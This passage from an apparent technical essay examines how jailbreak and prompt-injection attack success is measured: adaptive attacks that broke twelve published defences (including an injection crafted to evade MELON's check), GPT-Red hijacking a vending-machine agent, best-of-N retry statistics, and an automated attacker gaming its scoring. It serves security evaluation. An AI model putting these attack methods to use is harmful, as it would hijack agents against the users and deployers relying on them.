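| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

For PAIR, Union Coverage combines the three sets of instructions at three rounds, while the mean covers all nine combinations. Union Coverage exceeds the best single result by 18 to 33 points. The Llama result is the most striking because a reader who saw only the 17% would miss more than half the goals that some version of the attack achieved. The targets are all small open models. Maple and colleagues left out closed frontier models because running every combination on them would have cost too much.

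They interpret the gap as a sign that different settings suit different goals. That may be right, but more settings also mean more tries. With one round of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the three sets of instructions achieved 19%, 17% and 24% of goals separately and 48% together. If each had succeeded on a random selection of goals, the combined figure would have been about 49%. The successes could reflect real differences between the instructions or luck in single responses. Running the best set of instructions three times would help to show which.

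Union Coverage also accumulates the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful and its errors are independent, then with 36 responses per goal it would count about 30% of goals as successful attacks even if every response were safe. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that two judges could differ by as much as 58 points on this kind of coverage. But the size of the problem varies. In other comparisons in the paper, a stricter judge substantially lowered the success rate per response but hardly changed coverage.

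The strongest objection Maple and colleagues consider is that the best ASR is the right number to report because it represents what an attacker can do. They agree that papers should keep reporting it, but reply that an attacker who tries several combinations can achieve goals that the best single combination misses. This is a good argument for Union Coverage but a weaker one for VSM, which depends heavily on how many useless combinations the tester includes. On Llama-3.1-8B, 24 of the 36 combinations never succeeded. Without them, VSM would fall from 0.84 to 0.52, while the best ASR and Union Coverage would stay at 17% and 43%.

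## Adaptive attacks and how much they change the result

Attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that bound can be very loose if the attacks don't suit the system under test. Testers can tighten it by letting the attacker adapt, though different testers mean quite different things by "adapt".

### Degrees of adaptivity

Suppose a developer adds a filter to an email-reading AI agent to catch planted instructions. The easiest way to test the filter is with a fixed-prompt test, which replays attacks that worked on older systems.

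A tester could instead run a general-purpose program that searches for text the model will obey. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which sends the target 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find one string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). But even a search this large isn't adaptive if it targets only the model and ignores the filter, which may immediately block the resulting strings.

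An attacker who sees how the whole system responds, including its filter, can attack more effectively. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an adaptive attacker as one who plants text in data that a working agent retrieves, watches what the agent does, and revises the text.

This attacker also gets more tries, which raise the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing from them. OpenAI separated the effect of learning from the effect of extra tries in an experiment where one language model tried to make another break its developer's instructions. The attacking model wrote the same number of attacks either independently or in sequence, seeing each result before writing the next. OpenAI counted a test case as a success if any of the attacks worked. The attacker succeeded more often when it saw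 its results, especially when it made many attacks.

An attacker may also know how the defence works. MELON, a defence for AI agents, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the user's request probably didn't cause it, so MELON flags the material as an attack. Nasr and colleagues first attacked MELON using an automated search that had no information about this check, and the attack succeeded in 76% of cases on one open-weight model. When they gave the search full details of MELON, it found instructions that took effect only in the ordinary run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

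Skilled people can drop an attack that isn't working and invent another. Nasr and colleagues consider them the best source of attacks tailored to a defence, but skilled attackers are expensive and vary greatly in ability.

These degrees of adaptivity can't be strictly ranked, because a talented person may know nothing about the defence while a program may have its source code. Some attackers see only the model's replies, and others see the probabilities behind each word or the model's internal workings. Readers therefore need to know what an "adaptive" attacker saw and knew before they can judge how hard the test was.

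### From ciphers to chatbots

Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how the system works. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. A leaked key is much easier to replace than a whole design. For language models, the equivalent is to test a defence against someone who has read the paper describing it. The attacker in He and colleagues' threat model knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials.

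Researchers working on image classifiers had to relearn this principle. They kept publishing defences that others soon broke with variants of simple, known attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described the problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues returned to it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Researchers came to expect a convincing evaluation to include a strong attack adapted to the defence.

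For image models, a short program could break most defences far more effectively than a person working by hand. Researchers built similar programs for language models, but Nasr and colleagues describe them as slow, expensive and often worse than a skilled person. Many testers therefore reuse old lists of prompts or run a generic search for attacks with a small budget. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how image defences were tested a decade earlier.

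### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against stronger attackers. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add wording to the prompt that reminds the model what it should do. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker.

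The attacks came from four families, all of which repeatedly propose a prompt, score the result and build on the most promising attempts:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal workings to estimate which changes of wording would help. Nasr and colleagues used one only against RPO.
- In reinforcement learning, the attacker is itself a language model, and training rewards it for attacks that score well. It had 32 sessions of five rounds for each test case.
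- In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts with the help of another model's feedback, for up to 800 queries.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission.

Nasr and colleagues didn't run every attack on every defence. They chose the ones they thought most likely to work.

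The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The search attack raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from a reported 2% to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. PIGuard held up better than the other filters, but the search attack still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

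The table below gives more detailed results for AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent working with email, calendars and similar tools. "Fixed" is the success rate of one standard injection included in the benchmark. "Search" is the share of scenarios in which the search attack found at least one working injection. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

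| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search | Gemini tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
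| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns are the clearest argument against relying on fixed prompts. The standard injection never worked on this model, even with no defence, so a developer who tested only with that injection could not have learned whether any defence helped. The search attack found weaknesses in every row, and the results differed widely between rows.

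However, the headline figure of 90% doesn't hold for GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues say that the prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. This is nearly true for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 of the 80 scenarios. Some of that drop could be luck, because the search's results vary a lot between runs. They think a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

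PIGuard got a better result, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and did far less to stop the attack.

The table also exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the fixed injection got one try per scenario and the search got up to 800. When the search succeeded against Gemini, though, it took a median of only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence.

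### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared the search attack with their human competitors on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them and the people collectively on 100%. The search had one run, while the people were a crowd of up to several hundred and were credited with a scenario if any one of them succeeded. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

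Most human submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any one of the six versions of the defended agent. A developer could quote that figure even though people broke every scenario in the same competition. The share of submissions that succeed is also a poor guide to whether a defence helps. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but the difference could also come from who submitted and how hard they tried.

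In a separate competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. That result doesn't help anyone choose among the models, even though the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them.

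The competition also helped explain why reused attacks do so badly. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A list of prompts that succeeded against last year's models is therefore likely to make a stronger new model look almost invulnerable.

### What the twelve failures prove

Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure as closely as they could, so goals, models and measures of success differ between defences, and they warn that their numbers are not comparable. The rows of the table above are safer to compare because they share a benchmark and an attack, although some scenarios were excluded for Protect AI. But Circuit Breakers' 100% and PIGuard's 71% come from different tests of different kinds of attack.

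Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers large budgets, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They would not count a defence as cryptographically secure if a cluster of graphics processors could overcome it in a day. That standard is reasonable for a claim that a defence stops attacks, but less useful to a developer who only wants to make attacks too expensive for most attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks.

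The result also depends on which defences are tested. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside material. Planted text can't change an existing plan, so their attack would have failed in most of the scenarios they used. They object that this approach suits only a limited set of tasks and makes the agent less useful. Even so, their results are much stronger evidence about defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text than about those that limit what the text can do.

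Automated attackers can also exploit the scoring. While attacking StruQ, one learned to repeat a string many times, because models tend to echo repeated text and the scoring rewarded the echo. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited the scoring. Without such a check, an adaptive test may partly measure how well the attacker has adapted to the scoring.

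### Practising first and attacking once

An attacker who can't see how a victim's agent responds to a prompt injection can still practise on another copy of the system and use only the finished attack on the victim. Tests that work this way give each test case a single attempt, so they also avoid the problem of unequal tries.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published such a test, now available as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The target was an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks. Red-teamers from the institute and its UK counterpart developed new attacks on a random selection of user tasks in a simulated workplace, then tried them on other tasks from the same workplace. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for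 the strongest new one.

Both figures are for the best attack in their group, and neither depends on retrying a failed attack, so most of the rise must come from designing attacks for this model. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other simulated settings, so their success did not depend only on a quirk of the workplace tasks. This is the clearest measurement of how much adapting attacks changes the result, although it covers only one model, which is now several generations old.

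Google DeepMind tests Gemini in a similar way. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants an agent to send out private information from a user's conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the information or what else the user has said. The testers use automated attacks to develop a piece of text on one set of invented conversations, then insert it into 500 others. The score is the share of those 500 conversations from which the best text extracts the information.

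This is the maximum over attacks of the average over cases, because the attacker has to choose one text for every case. Nasr and colleagues' search could find a different injection for each scenario, which is easier. Even under the stricter rule, at least one of the three attack methods that Shi and colleagues used succeeded on more than 70% of conversations in every setting. One method, which explores a branching tree of rewritten attacks, came close to 100% in nearly all settings. The testers picked the best text by its score on the same 500 conversations, which inflates the result, but only slightly because each method produced fewer than 20 candidates.

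These figures are for a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against prompt injection, and the public product had further safeguards. They show how strong the attacks were, but not how much less effective a defence becomes when attackers adapt. Shi and colleagues report that small changes to an attack can get past many defences that do well on fixed tests. They also found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. General ability scores are therefore a poor substitute for security tests.

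OpenAI tried the same approach on a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. It gave GPT-Red, its automated attacker, a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Most attackers would not have such an accurate simulation, but many could pay for access to the same underlying model.

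### A smaller gap in a later study

The most direct attempt to repeat Nasr and colleagues' comparison found a smaller difference. In June 2026, He and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, both undefended and with each of seven defences. For each defence, they recorded the highest success rate among the fixed attacks and the highest among six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a rise of about 20 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rise was 11.5 points.

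Averages understate how much adaptive attacks weaken some defences. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all looked strong against the fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50% of the time. Someone choosing a defence by its fixed-test score would have been most misled about the ones that seemed best.

The 20-point figure is less reliable than it looks because the fixed attacks ran on 420 test cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have taken too many resources, so He and colleagues used what they call a "vulnerable subset". If they chose these cases because the model was easier to attack on them, some of the rise comes from the selection. With 40 cases, each success also moves the rate by 2.5 points. A fair comparison would run the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases.

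He and colleagues also had their own defence to promote. They trained it on a wide variety of generated attacks, and it kept the success rate of every adaptive attack they tried below 10%. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, likewise raised average attack success to 46.2% against a defence with a reported rate of 0% in some settings, then proposed a replacement that held their strongest tailored attack to 7%. Adaptive attacks like these are better tests than a fixed list of attacks. But in both cases the people who built the defence also decided when to stop attacking it, and many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had equally good results before outsiders attacked them.

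### GPT-Red

Human attackers may already be losing the advantage they had in Nasr and colleagues' competition. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by training GPT-5.5 against a changing group of defending models. The training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original task. This training used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for similar training of its main models. GPT-Red also adapts during each attack, since it can query its target repeatedly and write code to generate variations.

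In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of a public prompt-injection challenge, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals.

The 84% and 13% may be an imperfect comparison of skill. OpenAI's post calls them shares of scenarios, but its technical paper describes the same comparison using average attack success rates. It is unclear how many attempts each side had. Ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human attackers without access to the target and did much better when it could query the target, so some of GPT-Red's lead probably comes from this access and not from its special training. OpenAI also says that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

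This result is consistent with the competition in which people beat a search program. The organisers there counted a scenario as a win for the humans if any one of hundreds of people succeeded, and the program was a general method with no special training for the task. But the result means that a developer in 2026 can't assume automated attacks are a weaker test than a small team of people.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and its results for that model vary widely with the test:

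- When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the public challenge, none succeeded (its staff overruled one apparent success as a grading error).
- When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the same setting, fewer than 4% of attempts worked.
- On several collections of hard attacks and scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model's average rate of resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%, so attacks succeeded between 11% and nearly 50% of the time.

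A reader who saw only the result for the human attacks would conclude that the model was immune. The figure of under 4% isn't comparable with the earlier 84%, because it is a share of attempts and the 84% is a share of scenarios. It may also make GPT-5.6 look more robust than it is, since the model had trained on attacks from this same attacker and, like the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained, may resist unfamiliar ones less well. But OpenAI tested the model without the safeguards that surround it in a product, so the full system should be harder for real attackers to break.

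### Longer conversations

Attackers can also spread a request to a chatbot over several messages. Cisco compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models in May 2026, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% with a single message and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. The models also ranked differently under the two kinds of attack.

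| Model | Single-message ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Nova 2 Lite looks like the least safe of the three on the single-message test, but over several turns it had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models. Another Amazon model, Nova Lite, improved by 34.74 points. Attack success rates for Claude models rose from between 2.19% and 3.64% on single messages to between 11.16% and 16.20% over several turns. A setting within one model could matter as much as the choice of company. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a multi-turn attack success rate of 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on.

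The Amazon results seem to conflict with the view that more turns always help the attacker. An attacker who can send several messages can always send just one, so the best possible multi-turn attack is at least as good as the best possible single message. Cisco's results did not have to follow this rule because it tested particular sets of prompts, not the best possible attacks. Its single-message and multi-turn sets may have contained different requests or styles of attack, in which case some of the change in each row comes from the prompts rather than the number of turns. The multi-turn figures are also based on less data, with 1,456 conversations across all 15 models (an average of 97 each) compared with 2,006 single prompts per model.

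Cisco argues from these results that companies need protection outside the model. It sells such protection, so it has a reason to emphasise how badly models do alone. Even so, it published results in which two models did better under the attack it considers more realistic.

Cisco describes multi-turn testing as a way to capture attackers who adapt, but a conversation can have many turns without any adaptation. A tester who writes five messages in advance and sends them regardless of the model's replies is not adapting. An attacker who sends one message, reads the refusal and starts a new conversation with a better message is adapting, even though each conversation has only one turn. Cisco drew its attacks from a fixed snapshot of its own collection, including strategies such as rephrasing a request after a refusal. The attacks may have changed in response to a model's answers within a conversation,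 but that is much less adaptation than designing an attack for a particular model. Nova 2 Lite's 7.89% could rise considerably if someone spent a week looking for its weaknesses.

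## How success grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who can't think of a better prompt can still resend the same one, or try random variations of it, until the model gives a harmful answer. This takes almost no skill, and its effect is easier to predict than that of adapting the prompt.

### From one goal to many

If each try at a goal succeeds with chance p, regardless of earlier results, then k tries all fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with chance 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% after ten tries and 87% after a hundred. When p is small, an attacker who makes 1/p tries has about a 63% chance of success.

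Whether repeated attempts are independent depends partly on the test setup. *Depth, Not Breadth* describes a mistake its researchers found in their own work. One of their attacks always produced the same prompt, and they had set the target model to temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so their hundred tries per goal were the same try repeated. They raised the temperature to 1, ran everything again, and now recommend checking how many responses are distinct.

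A benchmark has many goals, each with its own p. The ASR at k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all of them. Putting the average p into the formula once gives the correct ASR only if every goal has the same p. The three invented systems below all give harmful responses on 2% of tries. In system A, every goal has a p of 2%. In system B, 10% of goals have a p of 20% and the rest have a p of zero. In system C, the values of p vary widely, and more than 40% of goals have a p below 0.1%.

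| Tries per goal | ASR, system A | ASR, system B | ASR, system C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 13% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 61% |

System A ends up with the highest ASR because its failures are spread evenly across goals. Once an attacker has achieved a goal, further successes on it don't raise the ASR, so a system whose failures are concentrated on a few goals has a lower ASR at large k. For a given average success rate, the ASR at k is highest when every goal has the same rate. The simple calculation with the average p therefore gives an upper limit, which can be far above the actual ASR, as it is for system B.

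*Depth, Not Breadth* reports results for two defences on Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. SAGE, which has the model assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual tries, but an attacker given a hundred tries per goal still achieved 12 of 100 goals. A separate filter stopped only 95.6% of tries, yet the attacker achieved 10 goals. If the filter had failed equally often on every goal, its 4.4% failure rate would have let the attacker achieve about 99. Someone choosing between the two by the share of tries stopped would pick SAGE and be no safer against an attacker who tries a hundred times.

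### Where the power law comes from

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which they first released in 2024, measured what happens over a very large number of tries. Their program makes random surface changes to a prompt, such as changes of capitalisation, and keeps sampling until the model gives a harmful response. With 10,000 tries it succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, but the shape of the growth is still useful. For most of the models they tested, it roughly followed

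−log(ASR at k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

where a and b are constants that differ between models. This is a power law. Once the ASR is high, the left side is close to the share of goals the attacker has not yet achieved, so each tenfold increase in tries removes about the same fraction of what remains. In system C, that fraction is a little over a third.

The pattern is odd because the formula for a single goal implies much faster progress. If p is 2%, every further hundred tries cuts the chance of total failure by 87%, so failure should soon become negligible. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted each request separately and found the fast exponential decline that the formula predicts. The power law appeared only when they averaged over requests.

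The slowdown comes from goals with a very small p, the chance that a single try succeeds. After k tries, the attacker has probably achieved most goals whose p is well above 1/k and few whose p is well below it. So the share of goals not yet achieved is roughly the share with p below 1/k. After a hundred tries, the remaining goals are mostly those with p under 1%, and after ten thousand, those with p under 0.01%. If there are enough such goals, progress slows, even though the chance that any given goal remains unachieved falls exponentially with k.

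Schaeffer and colleagues made this exact. Suppose the density of goals near p = 0 behaves like C × p^(b−1), for some constants C and b. Then for large k

−log(ASR at k) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. They also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in k implies this kind of pile-up near zero. It explains an exception in the jailbreaking data too. The ASR for Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law, and this was the model on which the attack had succeeded for every request within the permitted number of tries. It had no group of very resistant requests to slow the attacker down.

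A power law can't continue forever on a finite list of goals. Eventually only the goal with the lowest nonzero success rate per try is left, and the attacker's chance of still failing at it falls exponentially with more tries, as for any single goal. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) defines the "resolution budget" of a dataset as 1 divided by the smallest per-try success rate among its prompts. The results of a test with far more tries than that reflect the limits of the list more than the model.

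A success in this kind of attack is also of limited use to the attacker, because the same prompt often fails when sent again. For the preprint of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), researchers took text prompts that had worked once and sent each a hundred more times at temperature 1. The prompts worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini Pro. The attack mostly succeeds by exploiting randomness and seldom finds a prompt that works every time.

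### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Testing every goal ten thousand times is expensive, so researchers want to predict the ASR at a large k from a smaller test. Putting each goal's measured success rate into the formula can underestimate the ASR. A goal with no successes in the small test gets an estimated p of zero, so its predicted chance of success is zero at any k. But if its true p is 0.2%, it has an 82% chance of no successes in a hundred tries and an 86% chance of at least one in a thousand.

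Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating the whole spread of p across goals:

1. Make n tries at each goal and count the successes.
2. Assume that the values of p follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Find the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A count of zero now suggests a small p, not a p of exactly zero.
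3. Take the measured ASR at n and extend it to a larger k with

ASR at k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n / k)^α

System C has a beta distribution with an α of 0.2 and a β of 9.8. Its ASR at 100 is 39%, so the share of goals left is 61%. Ten times as many tries multiply that share by (1/10)^0.2, or 0.63, which gives a predicted ASR at 1,000 of about 61%, the same as the exact figure. A small α means that many goals sit near zero and growth is slow. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α means rapid growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

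The method was tested on 159 HarmBench goals with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From a hundred tries per goal, it predicted the attack success rate (ASR) at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Its largest error was about six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. The method can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given ASR. In three examples with a target of 95%, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

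The predictions were impressively accurate, but the tests were fairly easy. The true ASR at 1,000 attempts was between 72% and 100% in all twelve combinations, so the predictions had limited room to go wrong. Neither target, Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-4.1-mini, is a strong model by 2026 standards. A developer has much more reason to want a forecast when attacks succeed on only 2% of goals after a hundred attempts, and these results don't show how well the method would work in that case. Nine of the twelve predictions were also too low, and underestimating risk is more dangerous in a safety estimate than overestimating it.

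The beta distribution also builds in the strong assumption that no goal has a p of exactly zero, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as k grows. For system B this would be badly wrong. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which attacks never succeed on a fraction π of goals, so the ASR levels off at 1 − π. Choosing π is hard, though, because no one can tell from a hundred tries whether a goal's p is zero or one in a million. The confidence intervals they derive account for sampling error but not for the possibility that p has some other distribution.

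Feng and colleagues treat the judge's verdict as part of each random try, so the judge's errors accumulate in their curve as they do in Union Coverage. If the judge had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly flagging each safe response, independently of the others, a perfectly safe model would have an ASR of 63% at a thousand tries.

Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar method to estimate the exponent b. They fit a distribution that matches the share of goals too resistant to show up in the sample, then calculate the growth from it. In simulations where they knew the true exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a straight line to the measured ASRs. It remained more accurate even when the simulated data did not follow the assumed distribution, although real goals are less regular than simulated ones.

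### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer may care more about the most dangerous prompt anyone will send after release than about a list of goals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to forecast how dangerous that prompt would be. They assumed that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and applied extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as the highest flood in a century.

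One method for forecasting the worst of n prompts first estimates each test prompt's chance p of producing the harmful behaviour, even when p is tiny. It converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For the ten highest scores, it plots the score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high, and fits a straight line. It then extends the line to a share of 1/n, reads off the score and converts it back into a probability.

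In a simplified example with 1,000 test prompts, suppose that the most dangerous 1% have a p of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous 0.1% have a p of at least one in ten thousand. The value of −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when prompts become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the next two tenfold steps bring it to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a p of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. Even though the test was very unlikely to produce a harmful answer, the trend predicts that someone will eventually send a prompt that often produces one.

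Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and ran most of the tests on two Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the worst p in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the method Jones and colleagues used.

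In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because they could calculate it without sampling thousands of responses. When they instead sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term, 75% of their forecasts about whether the worst p would exceed one half were correct.

The forecast depends on the ten most dangerous test prompts, so a few unusual ones can shift it a lot. The largest deployment they simulated was at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular chatbot receives billions of requests. They think the trend would hold at much larger scales, which is possible but untested. A more serious limitation here is that they did not study prompts that change in response to the model. The method could be very useful for predicting what many ordinary or careless users will encounter, but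 an attacker who learns from refusals draws prompts from a different distribution after the first message.

### Claude Opus 5 at one attempt and at fifteen

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports how often prompt injections succeed in one attempt and in fifteen. The test has 28 scenarios, which Anthropic built with the security firm Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. It uses a fixed pool of 1,130 attacks that had worked on a range of models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. If the single-attempt success rate were 0.2% in every scenario and attempts were independent, the rate for fifteen attempts would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%.

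The same calculation for two other models in the card also gives more than Anthropic measured:

| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts | Fifteen, if every scenario had the same p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Those that survive the first few tries are more likely to be hard ones, so the shortfall doesn't mean that the model becomes more resistant with each try.

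For Opus 5, the one-point gap is weak evidence. The 0.2% could be rounded up from 0.15%, which would lower the predicted figure to 2.2%. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and at rates this low a few successes could change both numbers.

Two points also aren't enough to determine how the vulnerability is distributed across scenarios. If attacks succeeded on 5.5% of tries in one of the 28 scenarios and never succeeded in the other 27, the ASR would be 0.2% at one try and 2.0% at fifteen. A beta distribution of per-try success rates with α ≈ 0.025 and β ≈ 12.3 would give the same two results. At 1,000 tries, the ASR would be just under 4% under the first explanation and about 10% under the second.

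Other tests in the same card are better evidence that the failures are bunched in certain scenarios, because Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The coding and computer-use tests used Gray Swan's automated attacker, and the browser test used attacks from professional red-teamers. These figures are for Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards. The last column shows the result expected if p were the same for every scenario.

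| Test | Tries per scenario | Share of tries that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Predicted from one p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

Almost the same share of attempts succeeded in the coding and computer-use tests, but the attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. A developer would respond to these results very differently, because the computer-use failures may come from one specific flaw, while the coding failures are spread over many tasks. Still, 14 scenarios are too few to conclude that Opus 5 is generally safer in computer use.

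### Why one point is not enough

Readers who see an ASR at only one value of k can guess too high or too low for the rest of the curve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The single-attempt figure makes the model look fairly safe. The first two figures are close to what we would see if every goal had the same per-attempt success probability p, so a reader who saw only those might expect about 98% at a hundred attempts. The 63% figure shows that a substantial group of goals was much harder to achieve.

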